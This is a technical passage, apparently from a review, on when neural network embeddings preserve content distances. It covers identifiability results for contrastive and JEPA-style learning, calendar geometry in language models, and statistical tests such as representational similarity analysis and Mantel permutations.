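Third, a map that preserves dot products in this way must be a rotation or reflection, followed by scaling. Zimmermann and colleagues show this by differentiating the equation, but there is a shorter argument. Let e₁, …, e_N be the unit vectors along the axes. Their images h(e₁), …, h(e_N) have equal lengths and are at right angles, so they form a new set of axes. The dot product of h(z) with h(e_i) is τκz_i, so h(z) has the same coordinates along the new axes as z had along the old ones, up to scale.

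The preserved distances therefore come from the distribution of pairs. Since the log-probability of a pair falls in proportion to the squared distance between its latents, changing how pairs are chosen also changes the content metric. If the firm paired March notices with September notices because both announce trade fairs, a contrastive loss would move those months closer together in the embedding.

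The theorem also covers every latent, including typeface if it varies. A rotation preserves differences in typeface as accurately as differences in date, so the result is a metric embedding of all the latents together rather than of the month alone.

### When the pairs do not fit the assumptions

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem by passing ten latents through a random network and measuring R², the share of variance in the true latents that a linear regression on the embedding explains. R² was 99.4% when all the assumptions held, compared with 67.0% for a regression on the raw observations. The embedding's R² stayed near 99% under several wrong assumptions about the latents and pairs, but dropped sharply once the latents as a whole were more tightly clustered than the partners of a single anchor, because negatives were then as close as positives. As with any linear probe, a high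 R² is weaker evidence about distances than about whether the latents can be recovered linearly.

In a harder test, Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of an object whose ten latents, including position, rotation and colour, were distributed uniformly in a box. Their theory also covers boxes if the loss uses a suitable distance instead of the dot product. With such a loss, R² was 96.7%. Forcing the embedding onto a sphere, as standard InfoNCE does, reduced it to 65.7%. When they also made the pairs in the usual way, by cropping and otherwise altering each picture, R² was 45.5%.

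Uneven data need not be fatal. Suppose that far more notices mention December than February. The best score for a pair depends on how much likelier the partner is as a positive than as a negative, so it reflects how common the partner is as well as how close. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, model the pairs as

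p(s⁺|s) = Q(s⁺) exp(−d(s, s⁺)) / Z(s)

where s is a latent, Q lets some partners be commoner than others, and Z normalises the density. They then add two learned functions to the distance in the loss, one for each member of the pair. These absorb everything that depends on only one member, which leaves the embedding to preserve d. Ordinary InfoNCE has no such functions, and so implicitly assumes that Q equals the overall density of the latents.

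With this change, Matthes and colleagues prove that InfoNCE and three other contrastive losses recover the latents up to a linear map and a shift. The latents may be unevenly distributed and dependent on one another, as long as they fill a connected open region. In tests with ten latents, the average correlation between recovered and true latents was at least 0.95 in every setting for one of the losses, but fell to 0.82 in one setting for InfoNCE. The theorem relaxes the assumption about which inputs are common, but it still requires knowing in advance the right form of d, which determines what counts as close.

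Ordinary image training breaks that remaining assumption. Cropping a photograph to a small patch can change an object's apparent position drastically, while its kind stays the same. In Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, each latent therefore has its own concentration Λ_i:

p(z⁺|z) ∝ exp(−Σ Λ_i (z_i⁺ − z_i)²)

A large Λ_i means that latent i hardly changes within a pair. The AnInfoNCE loss compares embeddings using a distance with a learned weight for each dimension. Minimizing this loss recovers the latents up to rotations and reflections among those with equal Λ_i.

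In a simulation with five stable and five more variable latents, standard InfoNCE recovered almost nothing of the variable ones (R² near zero), while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups. When ten latents with concentrations from 5 to 50 generated images of digits, InfoNCE scored 77.4% and AnInfoNCE scored 99.7%. Losing variable latents could be useful for a metric embedding of the month. If the firm paired scans of the same notice in different typefaces, InfoNCE might discard the typeface, but it would also tend to discard any content that varied too much within pairs.

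Rusak and colleagues tested on real photographs whether a linear classifier could tell from the embedding which alterations an image had undergone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AnInfoNCE raised this accuracy from 57.7% to 80.5%, where guessing gives 50%. But accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 59.0% on the larger ImageNet set. They attribute this trade-off mainly to the alterations, whose effect on the latents can have two separate peaks rather than the single one that the loss assumes.

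The trade-off disappeared on rendered scenes when the pairs were made by changing the true latents. There, a flexible nonlinear regression on AnInfoNCE's embeddings predicted the latents with an R² of 0.94, but a linear regression reached only 0.38. The embeddings encoded the latents nonlinearly, so the mapping from latents to embeddings could not be an isometry.

### Prediction without negatives

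Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by matching or predicting the embedding of a related input, such as a later frame of a video, rather than reconstructing the input itself. Without another constraint, a model could do this perfectly by giving every input the same vector. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, avoids this by pushing the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in all directions.

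Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when this recovers the latents. They consider latents that vary independently, have the same distribution in both members of a pair, and change by a function of the old value plus independent noise. In the Gaussian case,

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z and the noise η are standard Gaussian vectors with N dimensions and ρ is between 0 and 1. The encoder must make its output h(z) standard Gaussian and minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². Since the size of the output is fixed, this amounts to making the two embeddings as correlated as possible.

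Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another. Across a pair, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. An output with half its variance in the linear part and half in the quadratic part has a correlation of only 0.855, so any curvature raises the loss. At the minimum, the map is therefore linear. Since its outputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, it is also a rotation or reflection, which preserves all straight-line distances between latents.

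More surprisingly, the Gaussian is the only distribution of latents within this class of processes for which every minimiser is linear. For other distributions, the function that is most correlated across pairs still preserves the order of each latent's values but stretches some intervals more than others.

Klindt and colleagues also show that the error is limited when the loss is close to its minimum. If the embedding's covariance is exactly right and the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the mean squared error after the best rotation is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the error is at most 0.11, compared with a variance of 1 for each latent.

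In simulations with up to 2,048 latents, R² stayed above 0.999. At 4,096 latents, it fell to 0.66 with training batches of 256 but recovered with batches of 1,024, so the drop came from estimation rather than a flaw in the theorem. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, R² reached 0.95 when the researchers sampled its poses from a Gaussian process. When the images came from an arm moving toward goals, a linear function of the joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the embedding. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian latents, because the joints also changed at different rates and their angles could wrap around.

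Angles and calendar dates are not Gaussian and do not lie on a line. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to latents on curved surfaces. Its main condition is that the latents' coordinates vary more slowly between paired points than any nonlinear function of them does. Points spread uniformly over a circle or sphere meet this condition if their partners arise by random drift along the surface and the encoder's outputs must have the same uniform distribution. Gaussian latents are therefore special only within the class that Klindt and colleagues study.

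An embedding with the same excess loss can be less curved on a circle than in the Gaussian case. If the coordinates have correlation ρ across pairs, the most correlated nonlinear function has correlation ρ⁴ on a circle and ρ² in the Gaussian case. With ρ = 0.9, that function's correlation is 0.24 below the coordinates' on a circle but only 0.09 below in the Gaussian case, so adding curvature raises the loss more on a circle.

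Nicollier and colleagues then tried three kinds of latents with three target distributions for the embedding. The Gaussian latent was a position in the plane, the spherical latent was a viewing direction, and the toroidal latent was a pair of joint angles. The table gives R² for predicting the latents linearly from the embedding.

| True latents | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Torus target |
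|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target scores highest in each row, but the table exaggerates how much a wrong shape lowers the score. A torus has four coordinates, the sine and cosine of each angle. The Gaussian target here has two dimensions and the spherical one has three, so they can recover at most 2/4 and 3/4 of the variance in those coordinates. The Gaussian target can likewise recover at most 2/3 of the variance in the sphere's three coordinates. The three lowest scores outside the torus column are all close to these limits, so they mainly reflect the targets having too few dimensions.

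The 0.996 for the torus is also the average of only the five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged 0.597, so the mean for all ten is about 0.80. But the unsuccessful runs had a higher training loss, so a researcher could spot them without knowing the latents.

A later experiment in the paper is better evidence about shape. Its latents lay on a product of two spheres with 128 degrees of freedom in total, and its Gaussian target had enough dimensions to hold every coordinate. R² was 0.795 for that target and 0.967 for the target that matched the latents' shape. Someone who doesn't know that shape in advance still has to guess it.

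### Separating content from style

All of these theorems leave the latents mixed by a rotation. The rotation doesn't change the distance between whole embeddings, but the distance along one coordinate may combine the date with the thickness of the type. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to undo the rotation by using which parts of the input each latent affects. For example, suppose the date affects 100 pixels and the thickness affects 1,000, including those 100. Together, the two latents have 1,100 links to pixels. If a rotation mixes them, both new coordinates affect all 1,000 pixels, which makes 2,000 links.

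DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. If no two latents affect exactly the same set of pixels, and a further condition rules out effects that cancel exactly, this recovers the latents up to sign and order. Differences along a single coordinate then equal differences in a single latent. The method doesn't determine which coordinate represents the content, so a person has to choose.

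An older approach separates content from style but does not recover distances. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) assumes that both members of a pair have exactly the same content but can differ in style. For the notices, the content would be the date and the style would be the typeface and phrasing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, training recovers the content block up to an invertible transformation, and that the recovered content does not depend on style.

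Such pairs show that two notices have the same date, but not how close different dates are. An encoder that satisfies the training condition still satisfies it after the dates are recoded, because paired embeddings stay equal. Requiring the embeddings to have a particular distribution doesn't determine the distances either. With two Gaussian content variables, rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged but twists straight lines into spirals. The result of von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore shows that content can be decoded from the embeddings and that style doesn't affect them, but not that distances between embeddings match distances in content.

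*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both sorts of pair. Training on pairs whose latents differ by a small drift, as in LeJEPA, recovers all the latents up to a rotation or reflection. Training on pairs with the same content but different styles then separates content from style. After the first stage, the part of the embedding reserved for content is Ac + Bs, where c is the content, s is the style, and A and B are matrices. Two inputs with the same content but styles s and s′ differ in this part by B(s − s′). If training makes this difference zero for every pair, and the pairs together vary the style in every direction, then B must be zero. The content part is then Ac, where A is a rotation or reflection, so its distances equal distances in the content.

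Of the results here, only this one yields a metric embedding of the content alone. It requires Gaussian latents, the right number of dimensions for content and style, and pairs that together vary in every style direction. If all the firm's pairs came from the same half-year, the typeface would never change within a pair, so the content part could encode it.

In a simulation, Hua and colleagues measured the size of B as 0.33 for LeJEPA and 0.003 for SplitJEPA, though both recovered the full set of latents equally well. The practical evidence is less clear. In a task where a robot pushes a cube, a policy given only the content part succeeded in 71.5% of trials after the camera moved, compared with 25.0% for LeJEPA. But a policy given both the content and style parts succeeded in 75.3%, so removing the style can't explain the improvement.

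Instead of trying to recover the latents, *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota et al., 2025) identifies the distances between them. Its models have a decoder, which turns a latent back into data. The distance between two latents is the length of the shortest path between them, measured after the decoder maps the path into data space. Suppose the data are pictures, and one training run represents a picture by the latent z while another represents it by w = z³. The latents differ, but if both decoders produce the same set of pictures, the shortest path between any two pictures has the same length in both runs.

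The distance is therefore stable even though the latents aren't. But it is measured between decoder outputs, so for scanned notices it would depend on differences in typeface as well as month.

### Geometry from the statistics of text

Language models usually learn from text rather than from chosen pairs, yet their representations of the months form rings. Karkada and colleagues argue that this happens because how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove the connection for word-embedding models, which are simpler than language models and learn vectors whose dot products approximate co-occurrence statistics.

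A twelve-by-twelve table can hold a co-occurrence score for each pair of months. If the score depends only on the interval between the months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. The table's eigenvectors, the patterns it only rescales, are then waves around the year, cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), where m is the month and k is the number of cycles. If scores fall smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues after the constant one. A model that keeps only k = 1 places month m at the angle 2πm/12 on a circle.

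If the model keeps more waves, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the distance between months m and n satisfies

‖φ(m) − φ(n)‖² = 4 Σ a_k² sin²(πk(m − n)/12)

This distance depends only on the interval but needn't be proportional to it, because the strengths come from the text. The faster waves also bend the ring out of its plane, which may partly explain why the ring in Mistral 7B curves through a third dimension.

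Karkada and colleagues found that the ring remains even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months together. Their explanation is that the time of year also influences many other words. If "snow" often appears with January and with February, the two months get similar vectors without ever appearing in the same sentence.

This geometry can arise even under superposition, where vectors overlap and interfere. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of the words in a passage and then restore it. When two words tend to occur together, overlap between their vectors can help the network restore the list, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. The networks arranged the word vectors accordingly, in clusters and rings.

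In both accounts, embedding distance reflects how people write. Their writing often matches the calendar, but it also associates festivals with summer. A model that learns from co-occurrence may therefore place "festival" near "July", and that association could become a spurious feature.

### Does good prediction guarantee the right distances?

Many models, including most language models, predict the next token y from an embedding f(x) with probabilities proportional to exp(f(x)·u(y)), where u(y) is a vector for the token. Even perfect prediction doesn't determine the distances between embeddings in such a model. Doubling one coordinate of every f(x) and halving the same coordinate of every u(y) could stretch the ring of months into a long ellipse, but it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in 2020 that if two such models make identical predictions and their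 outputs are varied enough, their embeddings differ only by a linear transformation.

In practice, two models' predictions are only close, not identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proves that two models can have nearly equal output distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while their embeddings are far from being linear maps of each other. That divergence is also the amount by which a model's average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible value, so a model can be nearly optimal and still have very different embeddings from another. The paper also reports such differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10.

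For example, suppose a classifier places each notice on a line and turns its position t into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) that the notice belongs to the first half of the year. One network places January to June at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and another places them in the reverse order. Both place July to December at −10. Both give every notice from January to June a probability above 0.9999, so their predictions are almost identical. But the notices closest to the July to December group are January's in the first network and June's in the second.

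Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, under which closeness does imply similar embeddings up to a linear map. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to one another by this measure. This gives some reason to expect large models to have similar embeddings, but two models with similar embeddings can still share distances that don't match the content.

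The bound of Klindt and colleagues shows that a nearly minimal loss can limit how far embedding distances depart from the underlying ones. Their loss is a squared distance between embeddings, and the target distribution fixes the scale in every direction. Next-token prediction has neither property, so a language model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its embedding distances match the content.

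## How can the property be tested?

Accurate predictions leave the distances between embeddings open, so researchers have to measure them. A full test has six steps:

1. State the content metric, and at least one rival to it, before looking at the embeddings.
2. Build inputs that combine every content value with every nuisance value.
3. Choose the layer and token that supply the embeddings.
4. Compute the straight-line distances between the embeddings, and the geodesic distances along the curve or surface they form.
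5. Compare both with the content distances.
6. Repeat the comparison on content values that played no part in any earlier choice or fit.

### Choosing the metrics and the inputs

A test can separate two metrics only if they give different distances between the values tested. A calendar ring and a straight line give exactly the same distances from January to July, so a test to separate them also needs months from the rest of the year. If the content has only two values, there is a single distance to fit, and every metric fits it. Tiblias and colleagues had this problem with prompts about who had left for vacation in a warm or a cold month, where six of their seven candidate metrics received identical scores.

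Crossing every content value with every nuisance value makes the two independent. With twelve months, sixteen sentence templates and two fonts, each of the 384 combinations appears once, so an image's font gives no information about its month. Modell also assumes independence in his Manifold Probe, a method for estimating the curve or surface that represents one concept within an embedding. He applied it to the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, with the release date as the content. Such data can meet the assumption only roughly, because fashions in titles change over the years.

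A small example shows what crossing can reveal. Let the content c be 0, 1 or 2, let the nuisance variable s be 0 for one font and 1 for another, and suppose that a network gives each input the embedding (c, 2s). The six inputs form 15 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Content distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same font, neighbouring contents | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Same font, contents 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
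| Different fonts, same content | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Different fonts, neighbouring contents | 4 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Different fonts, contents 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

A researcher who used only one font would see only the first two rows, where the correlation between the two distances is 1.00, but over all 15 pairs it is about 0.28. Inputs with the same content in different fonts are 2 apart, while inputs with neighbouring contents in the same font are 1 apart, so every input's nearest neighbour has different content.

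Averaging hides this failure again. The mean embedding of each content value c over the two fonts is (c, 1), so the distances between these means match the content perfectly. Comparing averages therefore tests only whether some part of the embedding tracks the content, not whether the whole embedding does. Cowley and colleagues average over prompts for each concept, and Wurgaft and colleagues over all questions with the same answer. That suits their purposes, but studying spurious features also requires the distances between single inputs.

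### Choosing the layer and token

Models such as Llama read from left to right, so the vector at a token reflects only the text up to that point. In "March is when the report is due", the vector at "March" cannot depend on the rest of the sentence. The researcher should therefore put the month at the end of the template or use the vector at a later token. A value can also span several tokens. When Tiblias and colleagues studied times of day, the last token of "19:37" contained only the minutes.

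Tiblias and colleagues used prompts that described three people who had done the same thing on different dates. They compared the vectors at three places in each prompt: the last token of the date, the last token of the prompt, and the token of the answer. At the last token of the prompt, a circle fitted the vectors best when the question was who had done it first, and separate clusters fitted best when the question was who had done it in a given season. But the labels also changed, from dates to four seasons, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the model still spaced out the dates within a season.

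Trying every layer and reporting the best one makes a good score more likely to arise by chance. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the layer on one part of the data and report the score on another.

### Estimating geodesic distance

Straight-line distances can be calculated directly with the formula. Geodesic distances are harder, because the researcher must estimate the curve or surface from a set of points that lie on it. Modell and colleagues build a graph by linking each point to its K nearest neighbours, and give each link the straight-line distance between its ends. The estimated geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest route along the links. If K is too small, the graph splits into separate pieces, and if it is too large, links cut across the bends of the curve. Modell and colleagues use the smallest K that keeps the graph connected, which was 10 for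 the years in GPT-2.

A single false link can distort many of the estimated distances. Suppose that the years from 1900 to 1999 lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve, with consecutive years one unit apart and the two ends 1.5 units apart. With K = 2, the graph links each year to the years before and after it, but it also links 1900 to 1999, because 1999 is closer to 1900 than 1902 is. The estimated distance between the two ends falls from 99 to 1.5. The false link also shortens the route between every other pair of years more than 50 apart, so it affects 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs in total. The correlation between the estimated distance and the true distance in years drops from 1.00 to 0.61.

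Modell and colleagues call such links "short-circuits" and report that they often had to remove links by hand to get reasonable estimates. Removing links by hand is risky if the researcher chooses them by looking at the content, because removing every link between distant years would automatically improve the agreement.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure length along the smooth curve they fit through the average activations, so they don't need the graph. For questions about months, these lengths had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve, lower than the correlation for ages.

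A fitted curve has no false links, but it requires an order for the averages. If researchers supply the calendar order, they assume part of the result. For example, one-hot vectors for the months contain no order, but a path through them in calendar order has steps of length √2, so its length is exactly proportional to the number of months.

### What each statistic measures

Some statistics measure the order of the values themselves. Modell and colleagues ranked GPT-2's representations of years by their graph distance from 1900 and compared this ranking with calendar order. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.97, so about 98.5% of the pairs were in the right order. This result supports a homeomorphism between a timeline and the curve. The correlation cannot distinguish an even timeline from a logarithmic one, because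 both put the years in the same order.

Researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation to test whether an embedding preserves the order of distances. They rank all pairs of inputs by content distance and again by embedding distance, then correlate the two rankings. Stretching the distances does not change the result as long as the pairs keep the same ranking.

Triplet accuracy is a slightly weaker test of the same condition. Each triplet consists of an anchor, an input with nearer content and an input with more distant content. The score is the share of triplets in which the input with nearer content also has the nearer embedding, so guessing gives 50%. Because the test compares only distances from the same anchor, it can miss changes of scale between regions. For example, embedding the values 0, 1, 100 and 103 at 0, 5, 100 and 103 gets every triplet right, although the first two values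 are closer together than the last two and their embeddings are further apart.

Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits a plot of embedding distance against content distance. A scaled isometry gives a correlation of 1, but so does any line with a positive slope, even if it does not pass through zero. For example, if the embeddings of neighbouring contents are 11 apart and those of contents two steps apart are 12 apart, the correlation is 1, although doubling the content distance increases the embedding distance by only 9%. Plotting the distances and extending the fitted line to zero content distance shows whether it passes through zero.

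Applying Pearson's correlation to geodesic distances tests for a local isometry. Modell and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.99 for years in GPT-2, using a logarithmic scale, and 0.97 for dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, using ordinary distance around the calendar. Cosine similarity between dates stopped tracking calendar distance when the dates were far apart, which is consistent with a local isometry.

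Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, written ξ, tests whether one quantity is a function of another. The researcher sorts the n pairs by content distance and writes r₁, r₂, …, r_n for the ranks of their cosine similarities. If there are no ties,

ξ = 1 − 3(|r₂ − r₁| + |r₃ − r₂| + … + |r_n − r_{n−1}|) / (n² − 1)

If similarity depends only on content distance, pairs that are next to each other in the list have similar ranks, the sum is small, and ξ is close to 1. If similarity and content distance are unrelated, ξ is close to 0. The coefficient corresponds most closely to the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, that the cosine is the same function of distance everywhere, though they require this only for nearby values. For the years on the logarithmic scale, ξ was 0.84. A high ξ doesn't imply that similarity falls with distance, because a function that rises and falls also gives a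 high value.

Distortion directly tests the bound on the ratio of embedding distance to content distance. It is the strictest of these measures, but it depends only on the pairs with the largest and smallest ratios, so one noisy vector can largely determine its value. It has no finite value if two inputs with the same content have different embeddings.

The next table applies four of the statistics to straight-line distances in embeddings from earlier examples. Ties count as errors in triplet accuracy.

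| Embedding | Spearman | Pearson | Triplet accuracy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months on a circle | 1.00 | 0.97 | 100% | 1.55 |
| Months in the six-digit code | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 2.45 |
| (c, 2s), one font | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
| (c, 2s), both fonts | 0.34 | 0.28 | 60% | no finite value |

The six-digit code has a higher Pearson correlation than the circle but a worse distortion. The code shrinks long distances more severely, but its distances lie closer to a straight line if the offset is ignored. A high correlation therefore can't replace measuring the distortion or looking at the plot.

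### Allowing for chance

The usual formula for the significance of a correlation assumes independent observations, but pairwise distances are not independent. Twelve months form 66 pairs, and each month belongs to 11 of them. If noise displaces the vector for July, 11 distances change together.

The Mantel permutation test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, accounts for the dependence between pairwise distances. The researcher keeps the embeddings fixed, shuffles the content labels among them, and recomputes the correlation between embedding distances and content distances. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of labellings with a correlation at least as high as the real one. The test preserves the dependence because it shuffles whole items rather than single distances.

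The six inputs of the small example have 90 distinct labellings, because each content value occurs twice. Of these, 28 give a correlation of at least 0.28, so p is 0.31. With one font, there are three inputs and six labellings. The correct order and its reverse both give a correlation of 1.00, so p is 0.33, and even a perfect correlation is no evidence against chance with so few items.

Cowley and colleagues had the same difficulty with water words and temperatures. Six words have only 720 orderings, so p could never fall below 1/720, or about 0.0014. So they pooled 18 words from three lists, which gave 49 steps from a colder word to a warmer one, and drew 5,000 random labellings. None of these matched the real agreement between words and Celsius temperatures. The random labellings still gave agreements well above zero on average, because two steps that start or end at the same word are similar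 whatever its label, and even an agreement of 0.3 would have been no better than chance.

In a crossed design, the researcher also has to decide what to shuffle. Suppose a network represents the months as one-hot vectors and ignores phrasing, and a researcher tests it on 192 sentences, sixteen for each month. The correlation between embedding distance and calendar distance is 0.50, although the vectors don't encode the order of the months. The correlation arises only because sentences about the same month are at distance zero on both measures. Shuffling the labels of single sentences would break up these groups and make the result look highly significant. To test the arrangement of the months, the researcher should instead shuffle the names of the twelve months and keep each group of sixteen together. This gives 0.50 every time, so p is 1.

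### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis correlates two tables of distances between all pairs of the same items, one from the embedding and one from another source. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in neuroscience in 2008, building on the idea of second-order isomorphism. The second table can hold content distances, people's similarity judgments, or distances from another network or a brain. The two sources can have different numbers of dimensions, because the method never compares their vectors directly.

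Cowley and colleagues also used it on metaphors. For "argument is war", they paired eleven words about war with eleven about argument, such as "attack" with "criticise" and "surrender" with "concede". They built the vectors from literal uses only, and compared the steps between words on each side. At some layers of Gemma 2 2B and two larger models, the agreement for this metaphor and for "importance is size" was higher than in at least 95% of shuffles. The result for a third metaphor, "ideas are food", was less robust, and at one layer it lost significance when they removed a single weak pair. Five professions with matching roles, such as doctor and patient or lawyer and client, gave a clear result in only 2 of 10 comparisons. The test was hard to pass because the shuffles' 95th percentiles ranged from 0.54 to 0.87.

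The simplest form of the analysis cannot measure how much each variable contributes to the distances. In the small example, it would produce a low correlation without identifying the font as the cause.

### Fitting the weights of several variables

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, estimate these contributions from the embedding distances. In the version that they ran, the predicted distance between two sentences is

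D² = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

where Δ_k is 1 if the sentences differ in variable k and 0 if they don't. They choose weights w_k of at least zero that bring D² as close as possible to the squared distances between embeddings, with a penalty on large weights, and score the fit on held-out data. To judge how much a variable matters, they shuffle its values in a way that respects its correlations with the other variables, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

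In the small example, without the penalty, the fit gives a weight of 2 to the content and 4 to the font. The font's weight reveals it as a nuisance variable, since it would be 0 in a metric embedding of the content. But because Δ is either 0 or 1, the model treats contents 0 and 2 as no more different than contents 0 and 1, and it explains only 67% of the variance in squared distance. A test of a metric embedding therefore needs to replace Δ for the content with the squared content distance, which here gives weights of 1 and 4 and a perfect fit.

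Jalouzot and colleagues applied the method to sentences in BERT, using the vector of a special token that summarizes the sentence. Among short sentences, the difference between a statement and a question, such as "He smiles" and "Who smiles?", contributed most to the distances at every layer. The type of subject ("he" or "the boy") came next, followed by tense. The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the difference between "he" and "I" became significant only from layer 7. An untrained BERT had nearly the same profile at every layer. Another 25 trained copies gave the same order of importance as the original. These results matter when testing for the month of a sentence, because grammar can account for a large part of the distance between whole embeddings.

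### Fitting a hypothesised shape

Supervised multidimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, searches for a part of the embedding that has a hypothesised set of distances. It first places the content values in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the hypothesis as well as possible. For a circular hypothesis, dates go around a circle. It then uses linear regression to find a matrix W that maps each embedding x to the position of its content value. The score is the stress on held-out inputs:

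S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

where both sums run over all pairs and d_ij is the hypothesised distance. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher numbers are better.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven hypotheses: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle with distance measured straight across it, a ring with distance measured around it, and equally separated clusters. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the circle scored 2.27, the ring 2.21, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and the clusters 0.46. The clusters fit badly, but the scores for the circle, ring and semicircle are close. Over 500 resampled versions of the data, the circle had the best average score in all seven models tested. Seasons fitted clusters, and durations fitted a logarithmic line. However, the duration prompts used values spaced roughly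 logarithmically, from one day to four years, and the researchers caution that this spacing may have produced the logarithmic fit.

Scores need to be compared with a baseline from shuffled labels. For the circle, shuffled labels scored about 1 rather than 0, because even a meaningless projection can spread the points out to about the right average distance. Two unrelated sets of distances between random points on a circle would score 0.97. The circular result for times of day in Llama 3.2 3B is therefore weak, at 1.21 compared with 0.99 for shuffled labels.

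Evidence from an intervention, as well as a good fit, supports the seasonal clusters and the date circle. When Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the directions the method had found for these tasks, the model answered fewer questions correctly. Noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

Low stress shows only that the distances match after a linear transformation. W is a linear probe with several outputs, so it could restore a circle from a squashed ring of months. Testing the embedding's own distances requires restricting W to a projection with a single scale factor.

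The method also compares every hypothesis with straight-line distances after the mapping, which favours metrics that straight lines can reproduce. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, straight-line distances through a sphere scored 2.29 and distances over the Earth's surface scored 2.12. No arrangement of points has straight-line distances that exactly match the surface distances, for the same reason as with the months. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model's geodesic distances do not follow the Earth's surface.

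Held-out data are essential because W has so many free entries. Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 prompts per task, in layers with thousands of dimensions. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear map can usually send the vectors to any positions, so every hypothesis could fit the training prompts perfectly. They therefore fitted W on nine tenths of the prompts and scored it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once.

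A test on held-out prompts is easier to pass than a test on held-out content values. If the prompts are split at random, most dates in the test set also occur in the training set. One-hot vectors for the months would then pass a test for a circle, because W can learn a separate position for each month. If the researcher removed every sentence about April and October before fitting W, the one-hot vectors for those months would land near the centre of the circle. An embedding that arranges the months in a ring would still put April between March and May.

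## What can make such a test mislead?

An embedding can pass a test on held-out months without representing the months themselves. Suppose a printer's ink fades a little each month, so January's notices are the darkest and December's the palest. A network that encodes only the darkness of the ink will put the months in order, and it will place April between March and May even if the researcher left April out of the fitting. Other problems can make a good embedding fail the test, or make a genuine match less meaningful than it seems.

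### Confounded stimuli

Representational similarity analysis compares tables of distances, and many different properties of the inputs can produce the same table. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using two systems whose workings they knew exactly. In one, the similarity of two inputs x and y was exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the distance between them, and in the other it was the cosine of the angle between them. The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles but had a low correlation for a set of dogs and aeroplanes.

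The result depends on where the inputs lie. For example, if birds are near (4, 1) and bicycles near (1, 4), the two groups are 4.2 apart and their cosine is 0.47, so both systems separate them. If dogs are near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (4, 4), those groups are also 4.2 apart, but their cosine is 1, so only the first system separates them.

Dujmović and colleagues warn that cross-validation and confound regression, which subtracts the effect of a known nuisance variable, may not prevent such errors. In the fading-ink example, cross-validation fails because the held-out notices fade in the same way, and regression works only if somebody thought to measure the ink. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues urge researchers to manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways.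 A researcher could print one notice in several shades of ink, which should not move its embedding, and then change only the month, which should move it by the right distance.

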